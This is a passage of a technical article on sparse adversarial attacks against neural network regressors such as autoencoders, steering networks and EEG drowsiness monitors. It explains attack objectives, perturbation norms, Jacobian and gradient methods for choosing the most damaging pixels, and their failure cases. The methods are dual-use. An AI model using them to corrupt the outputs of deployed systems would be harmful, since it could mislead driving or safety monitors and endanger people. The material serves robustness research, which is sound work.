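# Sparse adversarial perturbations against neural network regressors

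## What it means to attack a regressor through a few inputs

A regressor is a model that outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as a steering angle, a house price or the brightness of every pixel in a restored photograph. A classifier outputs a label instead. Both can fail badly when someone adds a small, deliberately chosen change, called an adversarial perturbation, to the input. Most research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers. Less of it covers sparse attacks on regressors, in which the attacker can change only a few inputs and aims to change the model's numerical output.

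The regressor is a function $f$ that takes $M$ numbers and returns $K$. An attack adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the clean input $x$, giving the attacked input $x+\eta$. The output shift is the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x+\eta)$. A perturbation is sparse when at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero, where $k$ is a small fraction of $M$. A dense perturbation changes all or nearly all of the input's entries, usually by very little each.

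Autoencoders are a common test case. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short internal code, the latent representation, and rebuilds the input from that code. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it takes in 3,072 numbers and returns 3,072 numbers, and the correct output is the input itself. A colourisation network, which predicts colour values from a grey photograph, is less convenient to test because the true colours are often unknown. For each object it finds, an object detector returns a class label, a confidence score and four numbers that place a box in the image. Only the box coordinates are the regression part. An attack that changes the label from "bus" to "truck", or makes the box vanish, does not necessarily move the coordinates, so these results should be recorded separately from coordinate errors.

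### No boundary to cross

A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The inputs where the top two scores tie form the decision boundary, and an attack succeeds by crossing it. The distance past the boundary doesn't affect the label. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar observe in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) that regression has no such natural margin. Almost any perturbation shifts the output a little, so someone has to choose the attack's objective.

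One option is to take the largest shift available. The attacker fixes a set of permitted perturbations and looks for the worst one in it:

$$\max_{\eta}\ \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_0\le k,\quad \|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $k$ caps the number of changed inputs, and $\varepsilon$, the amplitude limit, caps the change to any one of them. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, a study of driving networks, state the same goal with a general norm limit in place of these two caps. Balda and colleagues start from the squared distance between $f(x+\eta)$ and the correct output $y$. For colourisation the attacker generally doesn't have $y$, so Balda and colleagues assume that the network is roughly right and use $f(x)$ instead. The distance then measures how far the perturbation shifts the output, which approximates the error only to the extent that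 the network is accurate.

The other option is a preset deviation. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, look for the smallest perturbation that pushes a single output up by at least a chosen amount $t$:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \|\eta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta)-y\ge t$$

Reversing the sign gives an attack that lowers the output. Their example is a monitor that estimates a driver's drowsiness from EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp), where an attacker who lowers the estimate could keep a tired driver on the road. A sparse version would minimise the number of changed inputs instead of $\|\eta\|_2$. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) requires only that the output move by at least $\theta$ in either direction. This definition allows a sparsity constraint, but the fog the paper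 adds to road scenes is far from sparse.

An attacker may have good reason to stop once the deviation reaches a preset amount. According to *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which works with 5G network data, a very strong deviation will be taken for an outlier or an anomaly, which defeats the purpose of the attack. However, someone has to choose the threshold $t$ by hand, and the same attack has a higher success rate when $t$ is lower, which is why Zhang and colleagues report their success rate at four thresholds.

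Does the lack of a decision boundary make regressors harder to attack? In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to make autoencoders rebuild a completely different image from the one they received. They tested 25 pairs of original and target images from each of two digit datasets, with 100 settings per pair for the balance between reaching the target and limiting the distortion. Similarity to the target rose nearly in proportion to the distortion until it levelled off. Classifiers seemed to behave differently, since the probability of the wrong class jumped abruptly. But their logits, the raw scores that the last layer converts into probabilities, showed the same proportional trade-off. This suggests that much of the apparent fragility of classifiers comes from that final conversion.

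However, their finding that autoencoders resist attack far better deserves some caution. Forcing a network to output a whole chosen image is harder than flipping one label. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) also argue that attacks on autoencoders often stall because the gradients that guide the search fade as they pass back through layers that shrink some directions almost to zero. A failed attack may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a robust network.

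### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three distances in wide use, $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Sparse attacks on regressors need two more, the $\ell_1$ norm and a count of changed groups. A small case shows how they disagree. Take a picture of three colour pixels, which is nine values between 0 and 1, and a perturbation that raises the red of the middle pixel by 0.3 and lowers its blue by 0.4:

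$$\eta=(0,\,0,\,0,\ \ 0.3,\,0,\,-0.4,\ \ 0,\,0,\,0)$$

The last column of the table gives the same measures for a dense perturbation that adds 0.1 to all nine values.

| Measure | How to compute it | Sparse $\eta$ | Dense, 0.1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ count | Number of non-zero entries | 2 | 9 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | Sum of absolute values | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.3 |
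| $\ell_\infty$ norm | Largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Changed groups | Number of pixels with any non-zero entry | 1 | 3 |

The sparse perturbation is the larger of the two by $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ but the smaller by the other three measures. A claim that a network withstands "small" perturbations therefore means little without a specified measure.

The $\ell_0$ count is not a norm, because doubling $\eta$ leaves it unchanged, and it is hard to optimise. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that finding the fewest pixels that flip a classifier's label is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and that the usual remedy is to minimise the $\ell_1$ norm instead. Balda and colleagues use the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, to show that when a regressor is replaced by its linear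 approximation near $x$, an $\ell_1$ limit is enough to put the whole change on a single input.

Counting changes by group is useful for colour images. $\ell_0$ counts changed numbers, which is the same as counting changed pixels in a grey image, but a colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and anyone who can repaint the pixel controls all three. With a plain $\ell_0$ budget of 3, an attacker could recolour one pixel fully or change only the red of three different pixels. Balda and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into predefined subsets and count the subsets that contain a change. A single-subset attack may change exactly one subset, within the amplitude limit. Grouping also applies to other data. Meng and colleagues feed their drowsiness model two values per EEG electrode, the signal power in two frequency bands, so an attacker who controlled one electrode would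 control a group of two inputs. In an image, a perturbation is a patch when the changed pixels form one connected region.

A sparse change can still be visible. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, propose the number of changed pixels as a practical measure of how noticeable an attack is, but they don't limit how much each pixel changes, and a white dot on a black coat is easy to spot. Modas and colleagues found that ignoring the valid range of pixel values can also inflate an attack's success rate. They adapted an older attack to the $\ell_1$ norm and fooled an image classifier on almost every picture while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values lay outside the range that an image can hold. After they clipped the values to the legal range of 0 to 255, the success rate fell to 13%. Results that report only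 a pixel count, without an amplitude limit or at least a valid range, can therefore mislead.

### Who is limited to a few inputs, and what they know

An attack is often sparse more because the attacker can reach only a few inputs than because they want to hide it. Someone who has tampered with one sensor can alter only that sensor's readings, and an applicant who fills in one field of a record cannot change the others. Someone who rents a roadside billboard controls one region of what passing cameras capture. Zhang and colleagues list several attacks on steering networks that work this way, using billboard pictures that people would notice at once. Sparse perturbations can also occur by accident. Modas and colleagues imagine a few raindrops on a stop sign that catch the sun.

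Fields in a record may differ in how useful they are to an attacker. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) measures how far a simulated adversary moved each field to mislead a predictor. In wine-quality data, alcohol content changed considerably and chlorides hardly at all. In real-estate data, distance to the nearest metro station changed a lot and longitude changed little. The study treats small movement as a sign of vulnerability, but the adversary may have left a field alone because moving it gained nothing. The measurements are also averages for each field, and they don't show what an attacker could achieve by changing only one field.

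The attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from which inputs the attacker can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Meng and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which the attacker collects enough input-output pairs to train a substitute model, attacks the substitute, and hopes that the perturbation transfers to the original model. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes more levels of knowledge, including an attacker who has similar training data but not the model, and one who has past inputs and outputs but cannot submit new inputs.

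An attacker with black-box access to a regressor can measure how far each change moves the output, subject to any rounding the operator applies, because the operator has to return the predicted number. The operator of a classifier can withhold the class probabilities and return only the label, which leaves an attacker with little sense of whether a change helped.

### Measuring the damage

For a single output, the simplest measure of an attack's effect is the absolute error, $|f(x+\eta)-y|$. The output shift, $|f(x+\eta)-f(x)|$, can be computed without knowing the correct value $y$. An attack can shift the output and still reduce the error. If the right steering angle is 10° and the network predicts 12°, an attack that moves the prediction to 9° causes a shift of 3° but reduces the error from 2° to 1°.

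Averaging over many inputs further obscures the effect of an attack. In one of Meng and colleagues' tests, with a target shift of 0.2, the mean output rose by 0.20 but the root-mean-square error rose by only 0.10, because the model's existing errors and the new shift combine as squares. The error alone would therefore understate the effect by half. Any of these figures also needs a comparison with random noise of similar size, since a model whose output changes sharply under random noise can be disrupted without a carefully chosen perturbation.

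For images the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{peak}^2}{\text{mean squared error}}\right)$$

The peak is the largest value a pixel can take, and the mean squared error averages the squared differences over all output values. With a peak of 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and one of 0.001 gives 30 dB. A fall of 10 dB is a tenfold rise in mean squared error, or a bit more than a threefold rise in its square root. Balda and colleagues print the definition without the logarithm but plot their results in decibels. Lower PSNR means a worse output image, but the PSNR after an attack is of little use without the PSNR of the unattacked output, because an autoencoder that compresses heavily has a low PSNR even before the attack.

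PSNR also doesn't show how the error is distributed across the output. An output scores 20 dB if every value is off by 10% of the full range, but also if 1% of the values are off by the full range and the rest are perfect.

### History

Sparse attacks and attacks on regressors began as separate lines of work. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian of a digit classifier to build a "saliency map", which ranks input features by how well each would push the output towards a chosen wrong label. They reached that label in 97% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the features on average. In 2016 Tabacof and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attack on autoencoders, made a dense one. They first tried to drive the output directly towards the target image but got only blur, so they adjusted the input until its latent representation matched the target's. One-pixel attacks became prominent a year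 later, although Su and colleagues credit Narodytska and colleagues with an earlier mention. The method used by Su and colleagues needs only class probabilities. It keeps 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, mixes them to make new ones, and retains whichever does better. Changing one pixel changed the label of 64% to 73% of the test images, depending on the network, in an altered version of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs), and of 23% to 35% in the original set. In 2018 Balda and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a pixel-limited attack on an autoencoder.

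## How mathematical analysis finds the most damaging inputs

A 32 by 32 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who can recolour only one could try them all. With five pixels, there are about nine trillion combinations, before any choice of colours. The pixel-limited attack of Balda and colleagues avoids most of this search by replacing the network near the input $x$ with a linear function. The attacker can then use a table of derivatives to work out which inputs matter most.

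### From output error to a matrix problem

With a limit on the size of the perturbation in some norm $p$, the squared-error objective of Balda and colleagues is

$$\max_{\eta}\ \|f(x+\eta)-y\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

A neural network is too irregular for anyone to solve this exactly in general, so they linearise it:

$$f(x+\eta)\approx f(x)+J\eta$$

The Jacobian $J$ has one row per output and one column per input. Column $i$, written $J_i$, holds the response of every output to a small change in input $i$. In an earlier paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), the same three researchers give a formula for the Jacobian of a network with $L$ plain layers:

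$$J=D_L W_L\cdots D_2 W_2\,D_1 W_1$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the current input. The attacker needs every weight to compute this, so the method is white-box.

Let $r=f(x)-y$ be the error that the network makes before any attack. Under the linear approximation, the squared error after the attack is

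$$\|r+J\eta\|_2^2=\|r\|_2^2+2\,r^{T}J\eta+\|J\eta\|_2^2$$

The attacker has no influence over $\|r\|_2^2$. The middle term drops out as well, because Balda and colleagues take the network to be roughly right, so that $r$ is nearly zero. That leaves

$$\max_{\eta}\ \|J\eta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

and $\|J\eta\|_2$ is simply the output shift of the linearised network.

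A small example will serve for most of what follows. Take a regressor with four inputs and two outputs, whose Jacobian at $x$ is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&2&2\\0&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising input 1 by 0.1 shifts the outputs by (0.3, 0), and lowering it by 0.1 shifts them by (−0.3, 0). Both shifts have length 0.30, so they are equivalent in the simplified problem, but they can affect the error differently. If the network is already off by $r=(0.2,\,0)$, raising input 1 increases the error from 0.2 to 0.5, while lowering it reduces the error to 0.1.

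*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by running the real network on both $+\eta$ and $-\eta$ and keeping whichever gives an output further from the true value, if that value is known. This can still miss the most damaging input. With $r=(0,\,0.3)$, changing input 1 gives an error of 0.42 whichever sign the attacker picks. Raising input 3 would give 0.54, but the attack never tests it because input 3 causes a slightly smaller shift than input 1. The output $f(x)$ is therefore a good substitute for the true value only when the network's own error is small compared with the shift the attacker can cause.

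### Why an ℓ1 limit singles out one input

The product $J\eta$ is a sum of columns, each multiplied by the change to its input. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|J\eta\|_2=\Big\|\sum_i \eta_i J_i\Big\|_2\le\sum_i|\eta_i|\,\|J_i\|_2\le\|\eta\|_1\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2$$

An $\ell_1$ limit of $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the shift to $\varepsilon$ times the length of the longest column. The attacker reaches that maximum by putting the whole budget on the input with the longest column. Splitting the budget across inputs can't increase the shift, because an average of column lengths can't exceed the longest column's length, and columns that point in different directions add up to less than their combined length.

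In the example, the columns have lengths 3, 1.41, 2.83 and 2.24. Putting the whole budget of 0.1 on input 1 shifts the output by 0.30, while splitting it equally between inputs 1 and 3 shifts it by 0.27. In a grey image each input is one pixel, so changing only input 1 is already a one-pixel attack.

Other limits lead to dense perturbations. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best perturbation is the eigenvector of $J^{T}J$ with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length $\varepsilon$. In the example, this perturbation is roughly 0.1 × (0.59, 0.29, 0.58, 0.49), which changes all four inputs and shifts the output by 0.46. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, every input can change by the full $\varepsilon$, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Balda and colleagues mention an approximation by semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices), but the computation required grows with the sixth power of the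 number of inputs, making it impractical for all but very small images.

### Other output norms, and inputs that are off limits

Gupta and colleagues work with tables of data, where one column may run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000. They therefore measure each perturbation relative to the spread of the data, with a weighting matrix $\Sigma$ that is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs:

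$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\eta\|_p\le\delta$$

The output shift can also be measured in other norms. With $A=J\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\eta=\delta\,\Sigma^{1/2}u$, the task is to find the vector $u$ of unit $p$-norm that maximizes $\|Au\|_q$. This problem has explicit solutions for at least six combinations of input norm $p$ and output norm $q$.

| Input norm $p$ | Output norm $q$ | Best $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All on the column of $A$ with the largest $\ell_1$ norm |
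| 1 | 2 | All on the column with the largest $\ell_2$ norm |
| 1 | ∞ | All on the column that contains the largest absolute entry |
| 2 | 2 | The leading eigenvector of $A^{T}A$ |
| 2 | ∞ | Parallel to the row of $A$ with the largest $\ell_2$ norm |
| ∞ | ∞ | The signs of the entries in the row with the largest $\ell_1$ norm |

The word "minimize" in the paper's statement of this problem should be "maximize", because the minimum is the zero vector and every solution in the list is a maximum. The description of an optional refinement step contains the same error.

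All three combinations with $p=1$ put the whole change on one entry of $u$, but which entry depends on how the attacker measures damage. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, changing input 1 of the example network causes the largest $\ell_2$ shift, while changing input 3 causes the largest sum of absolute shifts because its column adds up to 4, compared with 3 for input 1.

The weighting also affects which input is the most damaging. When $\Sigma$ is diagonal, the weighting multiplies each column by the standard deviation of its input, so an input with a smaller derivative can outrank one with a larger derivative if its standard deviation is large enough. If $\Sigma$ includes correlations between inputs, the attack is generally no longer sparse. The vector $u$ still has a single non-zero entry, but $\eta=\delta\,\Sigma^{1/2}u$ is a multiple of one column of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which changes every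 input correlated with the chosen one.

An attacker may be unable to change some inputs, at least without being noticed. Gupta and colleagues give the example of unordered categories, such as an airline's name, where any change is easy to notice. They introduce a diagonal masking matrix $D$, with a 1 for each input under attack and a 0 for the rest, and replace $\Sigma^{1/2}$ with $D\Sigma^{1/2}D$. The solutions in the table then apply as written and do not change the masked inputs.

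The optimisation has to include the mask from the start. Suppose an attacker on the example network can reach only inputs 3 and 4. The unmasked $\ell_1$ solution changes only input 1, so applying the mask afterwards removes the whole perturbation. Optimising with the mask instead changes input 3, for a shift of 0.28. But a mask only restricts the attack to inputs chosen in advance. Finding the best $k$ inputs would mean comparing masks, and with 3,072 inputs there are 4.7 million possible masks for $k = 2$ alone.

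### One pixel: corners, signs and a greedy rule

An $\ell_1$ limit would put the whole change on only one of a colour pixel's three values, so Balda and colleagues use an amplitude limit instead for the single-subset attack. They solve the problem for each subset separately and keep the best result.

Within a subset, $\|J\eta\|_2^2$ is a convex function of $\eta$, which means it curves upwards like a bowl. The permitted changes form a box, with each value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A bowl over a box reaches its greatest height at a corner, so every input in the subset should move by the full $\varepsilon$, either up or down. What remains is a choice of signs $\rho_i=\pm1$:

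$$\Big\|\sum_i\rho_i J_i\Big\|_2^2=\sum_i\|J_i\|_2^2+2\sum_{i<j}\rho_i\rho_j\,J_i^{T}J_j$$

The signs affect only the dot products. Two inputs should move in the same direction if their columns have a positive dot product, and in opposite directions if it is negative. With three or more inputs, these requirements can conflict. The problem is related to MaxCut, a standard hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. Here the groups are the inputs that go up and the inputs that go down, and the weight of a link is minus the dot product of the two inputs' columns.

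The hardness doesn't matter for a single colour pixel. Three channels have eight sign patterns, and reversing all the signs leaves the length unchanged, so an attacker only needs to check four. For an image of 680 by 480 pixels, that means 1.3 million short sums. (If a pixel value is so close to black or white that it can't move by $\varepsilon$ both ways, the box is lopsided and the attacker needs to check all eight corners.) The hardness does matter for large groups, since a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 values and about 67 million patterns to check, and a patch of 5 by 5 has about $2\times10^{22}$ patterns.

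For such groups, Balda and colleagues propose a greedy rule. The attacker sorts the columns from longest to shortest, gives the longest a plus sign, and then adds the others one at a time, each with the sign of its dot product with the running total. The rule is fast, but they point out that it isn't guaranteed to find the best signs.

Three columns are enough to make it fail:

$$a=(2,\,0),\qquad b=(0.1,\,1.9),\qquad c=(-1.8,\,0.3)$$

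The rule starts with $a$. The dot product of $a$ and $b$ is 0.2, so $b$ gets a plus sign and the running total is (2.1, 1.9). The dot product of that total with $c$ is −3.21, so $c$ gets a minus sign. The result is $a+b-c=(3.9,\,1.6)$, with a squared length of 17.77. The best choice of signs is $a-b-c=(3.7,\,-2.2)$, with a squared length of 18.53.

The three pairs can't all have the signs they call for, so one pair must have the wrong signs. The loss is smallest when that pair is $a$ and $b$, whose dot product is 0.2. The greedy rule fixes the signs of $a$ and $b$ before it reaches $c$, so it gives the wrong signs to $b$ and $c$ instead, whose dot product is 0.39. In this case, that reduces the shift by only about 2%. Each new column adds at least its own squared length, because its sign makes the dot product with the running total positive or zero. The final squared length is therefore at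 least the sum of the squared column lengths, here 10.95, which is also the average over all sign patterns.

### The best input need not be in the best pixel

Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 of the example network form pixel A, inputs 3 and 4 form pixel B, and every value may change by up to 0.1.

| What the attacker may change | Best choice | Linearised output shift |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Input 1 | 0.30 |
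| Pixel A | Both values up | 0.41 |
| Pixel B | Both values up | 0.50 |
| Any two inputs | Inputs 1 and 3, both up | 0.539 |
| All four inputs | All up | 0.89 |

Input 1 is the most damaging single input, but its pixel, A, is less damaging than pixel B. The other input in pixel A has a short column, (1, 1), while both columns of pixel B, (2, 2) and (2, 1), are fairly long and point in similar directions. An attacker who ranked pixels by their most sensitive channel would therefore mistakenly choose pixel A.

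The triangle inequality also gives a quick upper limit on the linearised shift. If at most $k$ inputs change, each by at most $\varepsilon$, the shift can't exceed $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ longest column lengths. For two inputs in the example, the limit is 0.1 × (3 + 2.83) = 0.583, a little above the 0.539 that the best pair achieves. The attacker can reach the limit only when the chosen columns all lie along one line. The limit applies to the linear model at one input $x$, and a certificate for the real network would need a limit that holds beyond that point.

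For a regressor with a single output, such as a house price, each column is one number, so all the columns lie along one line. The attacker reaches the limit exactly by picking the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute derivatives and moving each in the direction of the sign of its derivative. Conflicts between signs arise only with two or more outputs.

With several outputs, taking the $k$ longest columns and setting their signs by the greedy rule still achieves at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the upper limit. This guarantees about 71% of the limit for two inputs, but only 10% for a hundred.

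### Working from gradients instead of the full Jacobian

Storing $J$ takes one number for every pair of input and output. An autoencoder for 32 by 32 colour images needs 9.4 million numbers, which any laptop can hold. For colour images of 680 by 480 pixels there are 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, hence about $9.6\times10^{11}$ numbers, or 3.8 terabytes at four bytes each. (Balda and colleagues round before multiplying and print $8\times10^{11}$.)

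Their alternative is to linearise the squared error itself instead of the network. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the perturbation is

$$\nabla L(\eta)=2\,J(x+\eta)^{T}\big(f(x+\eta)-y\big)$$

where $J(x+\eta)$ is the Jacobian at the attacked input. This is only one number per input, and ordinary backpropagation computes it without ever forming $J$. The single-subset attack also becomes easier. The attacker adds up the absolute gradient values within each subset, picks the subset with the largest sum, and moves each of its inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. There is no conflict between signs, because in this approximation each input contributes separately.

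When the attacker uses $f(x)$ in place of the unknown $y$, the attacker tries to increase the squared output shift. This shift is at its minimum when there is no perturbation, so the gradient at $\eta=0$ is exactly zero. Balda and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at a small random offset $\tilde\eta$, where to first order it is $2J^{T}J\tilde\eta$, which is generally not zero.

Adding a random offset makes the result depend on the draw. On the example network, an offset of 0.01 on every input gives a gradient of (0.48, 0.24, 0.48, 0.40). Pixel B correctly ranks first, with a sum of 0.88 against 0.72 for pixel A. An offset of (0.02, 0, −0.01, 0) gives (0.24, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12), and pixel A now has the larger sum, 0.28 against 0.20, although changing it causes a smaller shift. An attacker can guard against this by trying several offsets and running the network on each resulting perturbation.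 For an autoencoder, the attacker does have $y$, and since the reconstruction is never perfect, the gradient at zero usually doesn't vanish. But it points towards increasing the existing error, which may not be the direction of the largest shift.

To attack several pixels, Balda and colleagues repeat the procedure. In each round they linearise around the current attacked input plus a fresh random offset, pick one subset, and change it by up to the full $\varepsilon$. Their iterated dense attacks instead divide $\varepsilon$ by the number of rounds. They suggest excluding subsets changed in earlier rounds, so that $T$ rounds change $T$ pixels. They present this as optional, but without it the attacker might pick a pixel twice and move it by $2\varepsilon$, or undo the earlier change. The printed algorithm returns the perturbation from before the last round, which leaves out one pixel. The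 paper's summary of solutions also appears to swap the ones for the Jacobian and gradient problems under norm limits.

Balda and colleagues leave an iterated version of the Jacobian method to future work. Iterating is difficult because the output has moved away from $f(x)$ after one round, so the middle term that they dropped at the start can no longer be ignored. This looks manageable for colour pixels. If $r$ is the accumulated shift, the attacker would have to maximise $\|r+J\eta\|_2$ over the eight corners of each pixel's box, although this still requires the columns of $J$ in every round.

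### Choosing several inputs together

Choosing inputs one at a time can miss the most damaging set even when the network is linear. Suppose three inputs have the columns (0, 3), (2.8, 0) and (2.8, 0), and the attacker may change two. The first input has the longest column, so a one-at-a-time attack picks it and then adds either of the others, for a combined length of 4.10, whereas the other two together would reach 5.6.

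Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, choose all $k$ inputs jointly. They add the constraint $\|\eta\|_0\le k$ to the problem of maximising $\|J\eta\|$ and look for an approximate solution by truncated power iteration. For an $\ell_2$ output shift and an amplitude limit, each round has four steps:

1. Multiply the current perturbation by $J$ to get the output shift.
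2. Multiply that shift by $J^{T}$ to get a score for every input.
3. Keep the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Move each kept input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its score.

Software can compute both products without storing $J$, so the method avoids the memory problem. In the four-input example with $k=2$, starting with all inputs up gives scores proportional to 24, 12, 24 and 20. The attacker keeps inputs 1 and 3, which are the best pair, and further rounds don't change the choice. Starting from pixel B also leads to this pair in one round.

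The result can depend on the starting point. On the three columns above, the iteration stays at 4.10 if it starts from the first two inputs, because the first input still has the highest score. If it starts from all three, the scores are 9, 15.7 and 15.7, and it finds the pair that reaches 5.6. Kuvshinova and colleagues note that the guarantee for this kind of iteration holds only in a narrow region around the solution. They therefore begin with a larger $k$ and shrink it gradually, so the attacker commits to a small set of inputs only late in the process.

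The method was tested only on image classifiers, with the aim of finding a single perturbation that would work on most images. A perturbation computed from 256 sample images and altering 5% of pixels changed the predicted label of between 15% and 95% of test images, depending on the network. The algorithm maximises the shift in a hidden layer, whose output is a list of continuous numbers like that of a regressor, so it would work on regressors without modification. The reported success rates would not apply to regressors, because they are based on label changes.

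### Large changes strain the linear model

The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance from $x$, the point where the attacker measured the derivatives. A dense attack makes tiny changes, but a sparse attack generally needs large ones to have much effect, so the approximation tends to be less accurate for sparse attacks.

The linear theory can rank inputs wrongly when the changes are large. For example, the regressor $\tanh(3x_1)+2x_2$ has derivatives 3 and 2 at the point where both inputs are zero, so the theory ranks $x_1$ as the more damaging input. This is correct for an amplitude limit of 0.1, where changing $x_1$ moves the output by 0.29 and changing $x_2$ moves it by 0.20. But $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so with a limit of 0.6, $x_1$ moves the output by only 0.95, while $x_2$ moves it by 1.2. Many networks use ReLU activations, which pass positive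 values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is exactly linear until a change switches a unit on or off, after which a different Jacobian applies.

A zero derivative doesn't prove that an input is harmless either. In their earlier paper, Balda and colleagues note that a perturbation $\eta$ in the null space of $J$ (so that $J\eta=0$) may still affect the output through higher-order terms, and that the attacker would then need a quadratic or higher approximation. None of the column-based methods would find an input that affects the output only through those terms.

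Evidence on how much a single linearisation misses in practice is mixed and comes from dense attacks. In experiments by Balda and colleagues, repeating the linearisation lowered the output quality of a colourisation network by more than 10 dB. Gupta and colleagues, working with much smaller networks on tabular data, refined their linear solution with further gradient steps and gained only slightly. Neither result shows how large the error is when a single pixel moves across most of its range. A sensible precaution is to use the Jacobian to draw up a shortlist, run the real network on each candidate at full amplitude, and keep the one that shifts the output most.

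### An ℓ1 limit is not a limit on the count

An $\ell_1$ limit and a limit on the number of changed inputs are different constraints, even for a linear network, where the $\ell_1$ solution changes only one input. In the four-input example, an attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2 puts all of it on input 1 and gets a shift of 0.60. Changing two inputs by at most 0.1 each stays within the same $\ell_1$ budget but gives a shift of at most 0.539, because the amplitude limit prevents the attacker from changing input 1 by 0.2.

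In the linear model, adding the amplitude limit back to the $\ell_1$ limit gives the same maximum as a count limit of $k$ with amplitude $\varepsilon$. The perturbations with an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $k\varepsilon$ and no entry larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude form a convex set, and at each of its corners exactly $k$ inputs move by $\pm\varepsilon$. A convex function such as $\|J\eta\|_2$ reaches its maximum over this set at a corner. A real network isn't convex in this way, so its worst perturbation may lie between the corners.

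In experiments on image classifiers, $\ell_1$ attacks typically change many inputs rather than one. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured the effective support of a perturbation, $\|\eta\|_1^2/\|\eta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ entries have the same size and the rest are zero. With total change matched, ordinary $\ell_1$ attacks had a median effective support of 37 values on CIFAR-10 and 215 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The valid range of pixel values explains a small part of this. A value between 0 and 1 can always move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so an attack can use its full budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 or 20 on ImageNet by changing at most 8 or 40 values, respectively. The rest presumably comes from the curvature of the networks and from attack algorithms that build up the perturbation in many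 steps.

They also capped the change to each value while keeping the total budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of at most 32/255 (an eighth of the full range) preserved a median of 97% of the attack's original success. Large changes to single values were therefore mostly unnecessary on these networks. Results varied more on networks trained on adversarial examples, and for some the attack needed to run without a cap. These tests counted a change of label as success. An attack on a regressor might depend more on large changes to single values, since every further shift in the output counts.

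The optimisation had to include the cap on the perturbation, as it must include the masking matrix in Gupta and colleagues' method. In one test, clipping an $\ell_1$ perturbation after optimising it gave a success rate of 4%, while optimising under the same cap from the start gave about 92%.

The attack algorithm also affects sparsity. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied $p$ from 1 to 2 on image classifiers and set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Sparsity was greatest near $p=1.3$, whereas the linear theory suggests it should peak at $p=1$. However, they had to use one algorithm at $p=1$ and another from $p=1.01$ upwards, and they attribute much of the odd behaviour to that switch. Their text is also inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations, so the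 peak at 1.3 is weak evidence about the norm itself. Against networks trained on adversarial examples, attacks with $p$ near 1 changed almost the whole image.

An attacker who cares about the number of changed pixels can instead approximate the count directly. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth function that gradient methods can handle:

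$$r_s(\eta)=\sum_{g}\Big(1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\sum_{i\in g}\eta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big)$$

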